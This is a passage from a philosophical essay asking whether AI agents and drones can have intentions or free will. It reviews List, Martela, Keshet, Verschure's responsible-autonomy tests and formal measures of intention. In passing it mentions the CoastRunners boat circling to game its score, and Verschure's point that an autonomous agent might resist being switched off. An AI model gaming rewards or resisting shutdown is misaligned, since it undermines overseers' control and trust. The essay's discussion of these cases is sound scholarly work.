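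List would drop the distinction because it may make functional free will look like a lesser version of the real thing, when in his view free will was never a physical notion. He is also more cautious than Martela about machines. Martela concludes that some current systems have free will, while List offers a framework for judging them and doesn't try to show that they do.

In 2023, Voyager acted inside a game. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* describes newer agents that write code, answer emails, pay bills and schedule meetings, and research agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments and write reports. This wider range supports Martela's argument, because the more things an agent may do, the harder it is to predict from a list of rules. The objection that AI systems act only when prompted is also weaker, because a system working through a long task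 stays active for much longer at a stretch. List answers the same objection by comparing an idle system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant.

Martela told Aalto University that free will is a key condition for moral responsibility but not a sufficient one. In an interview with ZME Science, he compared an AI system to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible. Similarly, he says, people can blame a drone while its developer "still carries the main responsibility". This is hard to reconcile with the university's statement that responsibility may move from the developer to the machine, unless the statement means that only a small part of the responsibility will move.

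List thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral cognition, which animals arguably lack, so blaming the dog would amount to correcting it. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* claims that his account is structurally ambiguous about functional autonomy, but he says explicitly that free will is not enough for responsibility. In practice, people who blame the machine may blame its makers less, a worry that motivated Stuart and Kneer's work.

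### Claims about language models themselves

Martela's claims concern generative agents. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models themselves, and the chatbots developers make from them, have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

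Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations. They take five conditions from competing philosophical theories, for instance that a system's internal states carry information about the world and help to produce its behaviour, and argue from studies of models' internals that language models meet all five. A system with desires must also be disposed to behave consistently enough that the pursuit of a goal best explains its output. Models' behaviour in games suggests this kind of consistency, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the evidence settles the matter.

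Their conclusion is therefore weaker than Martela's, but compatible with it. A chatbot may seem to have different goals under different prompts. An agent like Voyager keeps a record of its task and progress, which could give it some of the stability that a chatbot lacks.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that someone asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and it answered. They then argue that answering a question requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and action requires intention. On this argument, anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions should also accept that it has knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

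Cappelen and Dever also argue against two common ways of dismissing language models. The first is to say that a model is *just* a word predictor because it predicts the next word. They reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. The second is to point to a model's strange mistakes. They reply that small children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody infers that children have no thoughts or plans.

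A more careful sceptic would say that word prediction fully explains what the model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, which seems right. They add that the argument begs the question, because the sceptic must leave understanding and answering off the list of things to explain. This second reply is less convincing, because the sceptic could describe the evidence neutrally, as text that appears in response to other text, and leave open whether producing it counts as answering.

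The whole argument depends on that choice of description. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT "understands" a question mean the word literally. The Jarvis experiment gives them some support, since participants seemed to mean it literally when they said that the robot knew. But people can mean something literally and still be mistaken, so a sceptic can accept the experiment as evidence of how people use the word "know" and still deny that the robot knew anything.

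### Thermostats and chess computers

The intentional stance also fits a thermostat, which "believes" the room is at 17 degrees, "wants" it to be at 20, and so turns on the heating. If having goals amounts to no more than this, we learn little by finding that Voyager has them.

List replies that observers should treat something as a choosing agent only if doing so explains its behaviour better than the alternatives. In many older thermostats, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch, and attributing beliefs and desires to the thermostat adds nothing to that explanation. Voyager is different because no comparably short account of its workings would let anyone predict which program it will write next.

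List says the same of a chess computer as of the thermostat. Each position leads to exactly one move, so an observer can describe the machine as a rule that turns one position into the next, without mentioning choice. This is harder to accept for the chess computer, because a table of every position would be far too long to use, and the short way of stating the rule is that the computer makes the move with the highest score, which brings the goal back in. List acknowledges this objection in a footnote. People who play against a strong chess program predict its moves by asking what would be good for it. A defender could accept that the program is an agent with one narrow goal, since List allows agency to be richer or poorer. But then we learn little about how much a machine resembles a person who intends something just from knowing that it is an agent.

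The strictness of the test matters. In a draft of *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) required that viewing the system as an agent be "explanatorily indispensable", whereas later versions ask for good explanatory reasons to view it that way. Martela comes close to the stricter version when he claims that nobody can explain his two machines in any other way, and Spitenik might fail that version. Suppose an assassin drone compares faces in its camera image with a stored photograph and steers towards the best match. An engineer who knows this can predict that the drone will lose its target if the target covers his face. A guard who treats the drone as a determined killer might expect it to keep following the target by his coat. The design stance works better for such a drone, so List's test gives no reason to credit it with intentions.

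### From prediction to existence

Another objection is that attributing intentions to something can help predict its behaviour even if it has none. A viewer of Heider and Simmel's film who decides that one triangle is chasing another will correctly predict much of what happens, although the triangles want nothing.

The first triangle fails List's condition of causal control, because it would follow exactly the same path if someone erased the second triangle from the film. A wish to catch the second triangle therefore makes no difference to how the first one moves. Changing Voyager's task, however, changes what it does. List's view thus requires more than successful prediction, because the explanation must still hold when someone changes the supposed goal. A developer can run this test, but a guard watching from the ground usually cannot.

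A sceptic can object that the machine's computations already explain everything it does, so talk of its goals is a convenient fiction. Defenders reply that the same reasoning would rule out human intentions, because neurons presumably explain every movement a person makes. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that human free will is a real, higher-level phenomenon because explanations of human behaviour require it, and he applies the same standard to machines.

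This is a good answer to the claim that describing a system in terms of code rules out describing it in terms of goals, but it doesn't establish that the system has goals. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we must consider a system's architecture as well as its behaviour when judging whether it is an agent. With other people, observers can rely on shared biology and their own experience of intending things. A language model has learned from text written by people who have intentions, so it may behave as if it had intentions for reasons quite different from a person's.

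Having goals is also different from having intentions. The explanations that List describes require beliefs, desires and a choice between options, while Bratman's account also requires commitment. An agent that chooses the same task afresh at every step behaves just like a committed one until a slightly better option appears. Even Voyager's persistence is ambiguous, because the program around the language model returns it to a task when an attempt fails. A defender can reply that the commitment belongs to the whole agent, including that program, just as List attributes free will to the whole AI system and not to the computer it runs on. This reply is reasonable but needs evidence about how particular agents behave when their circumstances change. As it stands, Martela's argument supports the claim that these agents have goals better than the claim that they have intentions, and it does not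 address the further objection that people gave the machines those goals.

### The imaginary drone

Spitenik raises its own problem because nobody can observe a fictional drone. Martela decides what it can do, and a writer who describes a drone as hunting its victim has already taken the intentional stance towards it. Defenders can answer that the example is meant to show what follows if a machine has certain abilities. Philosophers often use invented cases this way, including List, who imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. Martela adds that Spitenik has only the abilities of present drones and that his conclusions apply broadly to current agents that use language models.

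The answer defends using a fictional case, but it leaves Voyager as the only real machine in the argument, and Voyager is a language-model agent in a computer game. Many drones don't use a language model. Whether the drone over the substation has a goal of its own in List's sense depends on how its software responds when someone changes the destination, blocks the route or moves the target. Two drones that look identical from the ground could respond differently.

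## The view that they have no intentions of their own

If an engineer tests the drone over the substation as List proposes and finds that a goal explains its flight, a sceptic can accept this and reply that the goal belongs to the delivery company. Other sceptics argue that nothing is up to the machine, that it doesn't know what it is doing in the way a person does, or that a language model only plays a character who has intentions. These objections are largely independent of one another, and some apply much better to language models than to drones.

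### Goals that came from someone else

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, but the goal of a warm room belongs to the people who live there. ACS's *Do AI agents have minds?*, an article by a philosopher, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It argues that a genuine agent must have goals that do not come from a human. AI agents do come up with sub-goals, sometimes surprising ones, but a sub-goal has meaning only as part of a larger goal, and the larger goals come from the people who program and instruct the system. The article gives the example of a footballer running past a defender, which is a sub-goal of scoring and has no such meaning outside the game. On this view, an AI agent has only derived intentions.

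The football example can also support the opposite view. A player whose manager sends her on to mark the opposing striker didn't choose that goal, yet she marks the striker intentionally. Most employees also act intentionally on goals they didn't choose. Tracing goals further back doesn't help to distinguish people from machines, because nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shaped their preferences. List points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped an agent's personality and beliefs, people wouldn't have it either.

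A sceptic can say that the player, unlike the drone, was free to refuse. This is a better argument than one about where the goal came from, because it concerns what an agent can do with a goal. But language-model agents do refuse some requests. If the sceptic replies that developers trained them to refuse, the argument again depends on where the behaviour came from.

Machines also sometimes pursue a purpose that no person had, as when the CoastRunners boat went round in circles. The sceptic can say that the circling served a score that people had chosen. Still, an investigator would not have learned what the boat was doing by asking those people what they wanted it to do.

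The engineer Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models borrow their meaning from people. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it is not mistaken in the way that someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Being about something is not the same as intending, but Keshet connects the two through commitment. A person who intends to keep a promise understands what keeping it would involve, and can later admit to having broken it. A system whose states mean nothing to it cannot commit itself to anything in this way. Keshet concludes that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

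He also denies that a model chooses when it gives different answers to the same prompt. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Software then usually draws a token at random with these probabilities. The temperature setting, $T$, controls how even the probabilities are. Suppose a model steering a drone can only answer "left", with a score of 1, or "right", with a score of 0. In 1,000 identical runs at $T = 1$, the drone goes right about 269 times. If the operator lowers $T$ to 0.25, it goes right about 18 times, although the model's scores are the same.

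Keshet is right that this variation isn't choice, but Martela and List don't claim that it is. They care about how the model arrived at the scores. Keshet thinks the model doesn't weigh reasons there either, because training rewards it only for predicting text, and because reasoning models pick among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score. That fairly describes how people train and run these systems, but it doesn't establish what a model had to learn to predict well.

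Keshet adds that a model trained on text has no contact with the things its words stand for. This point doesn't apply to most drones, since a drone with a range-finder has contact with the crane in front of it. But contact isn't enough for Keshet, who denies that a thermometer's reading means anything to the thermometer, even though it has contact with the air. He requires that the reading mean something to the system itself, which is much harder to test for than contact.

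### What is up to a machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a middle position. He thinks that language models act without understanding anything, and he calls them "intelligence-free agents". If he is right, a chatbot that books a flight does act, but with nothing in mind.

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. Floridi and Sanders had earlier defined an agent as a system that starts a change in its environment, and they accepted that by this definition a man called Jan is no different from an earthquake. Van Lier also argues that a model produces meaningful text only together with a user, who writes the prompt and corrects the result, so the partnership still depends on intelligence. Her argument, made in 2023, is weaker for agents that now work through long tasks without anyone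 checking each step.

Many philosophers call something an agent if some things are up to it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give the example of a cat. It is up to the cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. It is also not up to a Mars rover whether it explores, or up to the program AlphaFold whether it predicts the shapes of proteins.

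On their account, three things shape what an agent does: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of ways it can act, and its surroundings. The agent's actions then change all three. A single-celled organism that reacts to light doesn't qualify, because its reaction depends on what kind of organism it is and not on anything it has learned. Nor does a parcel drone whose route planner never learns, because after a year of deliveries it still turns at the crane exactly as a new drone would.

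If only agents can have intentions, such a drone has none. But a generative agent may come closer to being one. Two copies of Voyager that start in different parts of Minecraft will save different programs in their skill libraries, and may then carry out the same task differently because of what each has done before. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude only that language models are not agents *yet*. They suggest that developers might create an agent by combining the design of the simulated people in Park's virtual town with modules like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

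Some existing systems are hard to classify. In a self-driving laboratory, software forms hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out. The software works independently, but often uses methods that people fixed in advance. Van Lier leaves open whether this is autonomy or just automation at a higher level.

A machine could also meet the conditions without having intentions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately leave out consciousness and don't require beliefs or desires, partly because requiring them would exclude most animals. On their account, if a drone learns from its own flights, the guard needs to know that particular drone's history to predict what it will do. Similarly, someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables learns from that cat not to leave mugs there.

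### Knowing what one is doing

Without checking the flight log, a human pilot can usually say why the drone turned. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, a kind of knowledge without observation. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney follow the philosopher John Schwenkler's reading of Anscombe, which holds that an agent acts intentionally only if it knows, without observation, both what it is doing and why.

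Zhang and Varshney describe a man sketching a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he can say that he is drawing a robot and why he wants to draw one. Then he has an AI tool draw the arm. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that the tool did it.

Their main concern is for the man, who now knows less about what he is doing. Working with other people can have the same effect, but it does less harm. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the ship's plan, but she can refer questions about it to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney think the man can't refer questions to his tool. People learn to give reasons among others who recognise one another as conscious, and a system that isn't conscious can only simulate giving them.

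To count against machine intentions, this argument needs three premises: that acting intentionally requires practical knowledge, that practical knowledge requires taking part in this exchange of reasons, and that AI systems can't take part because they aren't conscious. The example of the man making ten carbon copies casts doubt on the first, since he can make them intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding. Zhang and Varshney mostly assert the third, although whether AI systems could be conscious is disputed.

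A plainer way to ask whether a machine has something like practical knowledge is to ask how it knows its own aims. If an agent writes that it will book the 9.40 flight, and books it because it wrote that, it didn't discover its aim by observing itself. But if it books the flight first and reads its own log when the user asks why, it is in the same position as any outside observer. Agents might work in either way, and Zhang and Varshney's argument about consciousness doesn't show which.

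### The character and the model

On the role-play view, associated with the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, the helpful assistant that most users meet is a character played by a language model. The same model can play a pirate who wants treasure or a tax adviser who asks for receipts, and neither aim seems to belong to the model. Saying that the assistant wants to help is then like saying that Sherlock Holmes wants to catch a thief. People need such descriptions to follow the story, but no one actually has the desire.

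*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) raises two difficulties for the role-play view. Readers of fiction know they are pretending, but companies design chatbots to seem human, and many users stop pretending. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. This is a reason to worry about how people use the systems, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

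The other, more basic difficulty is that role-play normally requires a player. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't intend to kill anyone, but he does intend to remember his lines and stand where the audience can see him. If a language model plays characters, perhaps it intends to play them. A defender can reply that there is no player, only a mechanism that continues text in the character's voice. But then the comparison with acting doesn't support the claim that the model has no aims, and that claim needs evidence about the mechanism instead.

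A software agent's actions can have real effects even when it is playing a character. If a model playing a travel assistant buys a ticket, someone is charged for it. Whether the intention belonged to the model or to the character matters little for predicting the purchase. It matters more for preventing another one, because new instructions might replace the character's aims without changing any aims the model acquired in training. A drone that doesn't run on a language model may have no character to play, in which case the argument that its intentions belong to a character doesn't apply.

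### Disagreements about facts and about words

People in these disputes often agree about how a machine works. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* separates two questions that they tend to treat as one, whether AI systems have mental states and whether it is appropriate to speak as if they do.

| Framework | Do language models have mental states? | Is it appropriate to attribute them? |
|---|---|---|
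| Mindless machines | No | No |
| Role-play | No | Yes, as a useful way of making sense of behaviour |
| Minimal cognitive agents | Yes, in a limited way and to some degree | Yes, within those limits |

Like Cappelen and Dever, *Three frameworks* questions the usual argument for the first view, which is that a model only predicts the next token. It draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the hardware that carries out that procedure.

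The article allows that a system's inner workings matter for some concepts. It calls a concept "deep" if whether it applies depends on how the system works, and "shallow" if this matters much less. It counts belief and desire as shallow. The two sides disagree largely over whether intention is shallow too. It is shallow as Dennett uses the term, but deep as Zhang and Varshney use it, because they require self-knowledge and consciousness. Two people could know everything about a drone's software and still disagree about whether intention is deep or shallow.

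The dispute over the earthquake is almost purely about words. Floridi and van Lier both know how Jan differs from an earthquake, but they disagree about whether it is useful to call Jan and the earthquake "agents". Similarly, sceptics who say the parcel drone's goal isn't its own agree with defenders about who set the destination.

By contrast, experiments can answer the factual questions of whether two copies of an agent come to behave differently because of their separate pasts, and whether an aim survives when the model changes character. Whether a machine is conscious also looks like a question of fact, though nobody yet knows how to settle it, but whether an intention requires consciousness depends on what people mean by "intention".

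Whether a system is called a machine or an agent can still have practical effects. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil observe that people rely on machines but trust agents like themselves, and give each responsibilities accordingly. Calling a system an agent too early could lead its owners to remove safeguards it still needs.

### Six capacities and a test

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure wants to replace the argument about free will with measurements. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026), the first of two papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, he proposes that an agent needs six capacities to be held responsible for its actions, each of which can vary in degree. *Free will is not an illusion*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, illustrates them with the example of someone who is late for work and finds a wallet.

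| Capacity | The person who finds the wallet | What Verschure expects without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Pictures the absent owner discovering the loss | The agent only reacts to what is in front of it |
| Endogenous drive | Has needs of their own, such as getting to work | The agent passes on other people's purposes |
| Leeway | Could look for a name, take the wallet to a shop or leave it | Only one option ever comes up |
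| Normative self-governance | Takes into account that it is someone else's property | The agent acts on its impulses without judging them |
| Diachronic integrity | Connects the choice to lasting commitments | Goals dissolve at the first distraction |
| Experiential ownership | Has a sense of having started and controlled the action | The agent can't recognise its actions as its own |

Diachronic integrity is the closest of the six to an intention, and Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, credits Bratman with the requirement behind it, that an intention formed now limits what the agent considers later. He measures it as

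$$\mathcal{T} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \cdot \left[\frac{B_0 - B_J}{B_0}\right]_+ \cdot K_J$$

$J$ is the number of steps the agent takes in thinking through a plan, and $J_{\max}$ is the most it could take. $B_0$ and $B_J$ measure how widely the agent spreads its attention across plans at the start and at the end, and $K_J$ measures how coherent the steps are. The plus sign means a negative value counts as zero. If an agent takes 6 of 10 possible steps, narrows the spread from 0.8 to 0.2 and has a coherence of 0.9, it scores $0.6 \times 0.75 \times 0.9 \approx 0.41$.

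An agent that never narrows its options scores zero. So does an agent that starts with only one option, because Verschure sets the score to zero when $B_0 = 0$. A drone on a preprogrammed route therefore scores zero for commitment, however closely it follows the route. That seems right, though the guard couldn't tell by watching the drone that it started with only one option.

Verschure's proposed tests, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), start from the assumption that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. The tester interferes with the part of the system thought to provide a capacity. If the capacity is real, the interference should change a particular internal quantity first and then the behaviour. Suppose an agent never enters restricted airspace. It may weigh the rule against its other aims, or a filter may delete any route that enters that airspace. Its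 flights would look the same either way, but interfering with the weighing would change its choices only in the first case.

This requires access to the inside of the system, which companies rarely give. Testers without access can vary the situations the system faces, but they may have to record a capacity as "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a fail. Separate safety tests include checking that people can stop the system. Verschure keeps these apart from the autonomy tests because an agent that did well on autonomy might resist being switched off.

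Verschure applied the method from the outside to AI agents involved in two security incidents in 2026. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that the agents failed at least three of the six criteria because people had set the agents' goals and rules and could change them. Verschure describes the agents as deficient in drive, governance and ownership, and "not identified" on decoupling, leeway and integrity. He concludes that they were acting as proxies for humans.

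Verschure, who designed the tests, is applying them here for the first time, and he says that no system has yet gone through all six. The verdict on drive also depends heavily on his definition, under which an agent fails if it pursues a reward someone supplied rather than a need of its own, however flexible its behaviour. The scoring therefore assumes the argument from derived goals. He answers the charge of circularity by saying that he took the six capacities from the long debate about free will, and that a system of any design could pass. But a critic who thinks that an employee can intend to do what her employer wants will still ask why an intention must serve the agent's own needs.

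Failing Verschure's test doesn't show that a system has no intentions, because the test measures whether the system is fit to be held responsible. His own framework predicts that a psychopath lacks normative self-governance but retains ownership of his actions, and psychopaths plainly intend things. Diachronic integrity is the capacity that bears most directly on intention, and he reached no verdict on whether the 2026 agents have it.

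## The view that intention comes in degrees and can be measured from behaviour

Verschure's tests work best for someone who can open up a machine and interfere with its parts. Other researchers try to measure intention from the outside, using a record of what the machine did and what was happening around it. Some look for statistical patterns in the record, while others change the machine's circumstances and check whether its behaviour changes too. Neither approach requires deciding whether the machine is conscious or chose its own goals.

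Some of these researchers also treat intention as a matter of degree, which fits everyday life fairly well. Two students may both intend to revise on Sunday, but one will drop the plan if a friend rings, while the other will drop it only in an emergency. The second student is more firmly committed. Degrees of commitment are different from degrees of certainty about what someone intends. The guard's figure of 0.57 is the probability that the drone is surveying the substation, and it would be the same whether a surveying drone would give up at the first gust of wind or keep coming back.

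### Five features of an intentional action

Pandžić and colleagues give a formula for each of five features of human intentional action. They take the features from neuroscience, relying heavily on a 2008 paper by Brass and Haggard. The formulas come from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. In these formulas, $A$ is the agent's next action and $E$ is the set of events it can observe.

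Conflict is competition between possible actions. The formula measures how uncertain an observer remains about the next action after seeing everything that is happening around the agent:

$$H(A \mid E) = -\sum_{a,e} p(a,e)\,\log_2 p(a \mid e)$$

If, under the same conditions, a drone passes the crane on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its conflict is 1 bit. If it goes left nine times in ten, its conflict is about 0.47 bits. A pure reflex has no conflict because the surroundings allow only one response.

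Control is the ability to stick to a goal despite distractions, such as a 20-dollar bill lying on the pavement on the way to work. For an action $\alpha$ and an event $e$, the formula compares how likely the action is when the event occurs with how likely it is in general:

$$i(\alpha; e) = \log_2 \frac{p(\alpha \mid e)}{p(\alpha)}$$

The result is negative if the event makes the action less likely. The control score adds up the negative results for everything happening at the time and reverses the sign. Suppose a commuter keeps walking with probability 0.96 in general, but only 0.24 when there is money at her feet. If she walks past the money, she scores 2 bits. But some malfunctions score just as well. If a drone usually turns back in high wind but one day flies on because its autopilot has frozen, it has also done something that the wind made unlikely.

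Memory is the amount that the agent's past actions reveal about its next one:

$$M(A) = I(A_n;\, A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a drone repeatedly photographs the four sides of a substation in a fixed order, its past actions determine which side comes next, so memory is 2 bits. Pandžić and colleagues consider memory the most important measure because it is a proxy for commitment to a goal over time. Habits also make people predictable, but they depend on familiar cues, so Pandžić and colleagues look for high memory even where the surroundings reveal little about the next action.

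Endogeny means that the action comes from the agent and is not simply a response to a trigger. For every single event $E_k$, the formula requires that

$$I(A_{t+1};\, E_{t,k} \mid A_t) \approx 0$$

An observer who knows the previous action should not be able to predict the next action much better by learning of any single event. An automatic door fails this test because an observer can predict what it will do from one event, someone approaching.

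Complexity is the extent to which the agent responds to its situation as a whole. The formula takes the information that all the events together provide about the action and subtracts the information that they provide separately, written $I_\cup$:

$$S = I(E_1, \dots, E_m;\, A) - I_\cup(E_1, \dots, E_m;\, A)$$

$I_\cup$ is the least information that the events jointly provide about the action, across all probability distributions that keep the observed relationship between each single event and the action.

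### Two coin flips

The standard example of complexity is the XOR gate, an electronic circuit whose output is on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose a drone receives two signals, each set on or off by a fresh coin flip, and turns if exactly one of them is on.

| First signal | Second signal | Does the drone turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No |
| Off | On | Yes |
| On | Off | Yes |
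| On | On | No |

The drone turns in half the cases, so an observer who sees neither signal has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the observer learns the first signal is on, the drone still turns in half the remaining cases. The first signal alone therefore provides $1 - 1 = 0$ bits of information, and so does the second. An observer who sees both signals knows what the drone will do, so the two signals together provide $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. Since neither signal alone is related to the turn, one of the permitted distributions makes all three unrelated, and $I_\cup$ is 0. Complexity is therefore $1 - 0 = 1$ bit, the highest possible score for an agent with two actions.

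The drone also passes the test for endogeny, although a few transistors could do what it does. Pandžić and colleagues say that none of the five features is enough by itself, and the drone scores zero on conflict, control and memory.

A washing machine has nearly the opposite profile. Suppose it repeats four stages of equal length and nothing in the kitchen affects it. Someone who can see only the kitchen has 2 bits of uncertainty about the next stage, and knowing the machine's past stages removes all of it. The machine therefore does as well as possible on conflict, memory and endogeny, and scores zero on control and complexity. Any case for the proposal has to rest on agents that do well on all five measures.

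That may be impossible for an agent with few possible actions. Any agent's uncertainty splits into two parts, the part that remains after an observer sees the events and the part that the events remove:

$$H(A \mid E) + I(A; E) = H(A) \le \log_2 k$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible actions. The first term is conflict, and complexity can't exceed the second. With two actions, conflict and complexity can therefore add up to at most 1 bit, and the XOR drone's complexity alone is 1 bit. An agent with sixteen actions has a limit of 4 bits and could score 2 on each. But a juror who can only vote guilty or not guilty is also limited to 1 bit, even though the vote may be as intentional as any other act. Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't help, because the two shares still can't add up to more than one.

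There is a way round this, because the two formulas use slightly different events. Conflict takes into account only what is happening now, while complexity also includes earlier events. Suppose the drone receives one signal at take-off and the other when it reaches the crane. An observer who sees only the current signal can't predict the turn at all, so conflict is 1 bit, and complexity over the whole flight is still 1 bit. Acting now on something learned earlier is a large part of following a plan, so perhaps such a drone should score higher. But its conflict score no longer measures competition between options, because once both signals had arrived, the drone could do only one thing.

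### Predictions without results

Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the account on data. They predict how four kinds of agent would score on simple tasks. A model-free agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and a model-based agent also predicts the results of its actions and plans ahead.

| Predicted score | Random agent | Reflex agent | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
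|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Memory | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Endogeny | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |

One of these predictions doesn't seem to follow from the formulas. Knowing about an event doesn't help predict what a random agent will do next, so the agent should get a perfect score on the endogeny test, but its predicted score in the table is low. Presumably Pandžić and colleagues don't want to credit an agent for ignoring its surroundings altogether, in which case they need to add a condition to the formula.

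According to the table, the random agent should also show more conflict than the planner, so a higher score isn't always a sign of more intention. Pandžić and colleagues mention earlier work by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka in which *less* uncertainty went with more intention. The account describes intentional action as a region in a five-dimensional space, but it doesn't yet specify the region's boundaries or how to weigh a high score on one measure against a low score on another.

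Even if the predictions come true, the measures would show only whether an action is intentional, not what its goal is. They avoid the problem that any behaviour fits many goals, but the guard needs to tell a delivery drone from a surveying drone, and the two could have identical scores. The measures might be more useful for ruling out a failed navigation system, provided the failure made the drone wander and didn't just freeze its controls.

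It is also hard to decide where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, and the scores would depend on that decision. Pandžić and colleagues say they have no general method for making it. For example, a generative agent might keep a to-do list in a file and always do the next item. If the file is part of the surroundings, a single event, the next line of the list, predicts each action, and the agent looks like an automatic door. If the file is part of the agent, the same behaviour may look highly endogenous.

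The formulas also need a lot of data, and the guard has data from only one flight. Twenty events, each of which may or may not occur, have more than a million combinations, and an analyst has to estimate how the agent behaves across them. The probabilities must also stay the same throughout, but they will change if the agent learns or its user gives it a new task.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

A counterfactual test can identify a particular aim. The basic idea, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, is that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume it maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the action whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted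 by probability.

They introduce the subject with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. If the man were going to die anyway, the bystander would still pull the lever to save the five, so his death is a side effect. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, and only hitting the man will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. If the trolley were going to hit him and stop anyway, the bystander would have no reason to pull the lever, so the bystander intends the trolley to hit him. People typically judge pulling the lever less acceptable in the loop case, so the test identifies a difference that matters to them.

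*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition to define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as in launching a drone with the intention of surveying a substation. In its simplest form, the definition compares the action $a$ that the agent took with another action $a'$ that it could have taken. The agent intended to cause an outcome $o$ by doing $a$ if $a'$ would become just as good for the agent once $a'$ was also guaranteed to cause $o$.

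Suppose a drone can fly straight home, with a penalty of 1, or detour over a village, with a penalty of 3. The detour lets it photograph a depot, which has a utility of 5 for the drone, but the noise wakes the villagers, which has a utility of 0.

| Circumstances | Value of the detour | Value of flying straight |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| The drone gets the photograph on either route | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
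| The villagers wake up on either route | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The drone makes the detour. If it were sure to get the photograph on either route, it would fly straight, so it intended to get the photograph. If the villagers were sure to wake up on either route, it would still make the detour, so waking them was a side effect.

A small change to the story reverses the second verdict, even though the flight looks the same from the ground. Suppose the drone can see the depot from both routes, but the depot is too dark to photograph until the villagers turn on their lights. If they are going to wake up anyway, the drone can fly straight and still get its photograph, for a value of 4. Waking them is now a means to the photograph, and the drone intends it.

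The simple definition fails when an agent has several reasons for an action. Suppose the detour offers photographs of a depot and a bridge, each worth 4. The detour is then worth $8 - 3 = 5$. If the drone is sure to get only the depot photograph on either route, flying straight is worth $4 - 1 = 3$, so it still takes the detour. The same goes for the bridge. By the simple definition, the drone therefore intended neither. If it is sure to get both photographs, flying straight is worth $8 - 1 = 7$, so it flies straight.

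Ward and colleagues handle such cases by guaranteeing sets of outcomes. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows and $\hat\pi$ another that it could have followed. Let $Y$ be a set of variables that includes the one in question, and $W$ the circumstances in which the tester fixes each of them. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\Big]$$

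The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, everything in $Y$ turned out as it does under $\pi$. The agent intentionally causes the outcome if this condition holds for some alternative, the actual circumstances are among those in which the tester fixes that outcome, and the condition would fail for any smaller $Y$ or $W$. The last requirement excludes side effects. Someone could add the sleeping villagers to the set that contains the two photographs, but the condition already holds without them.

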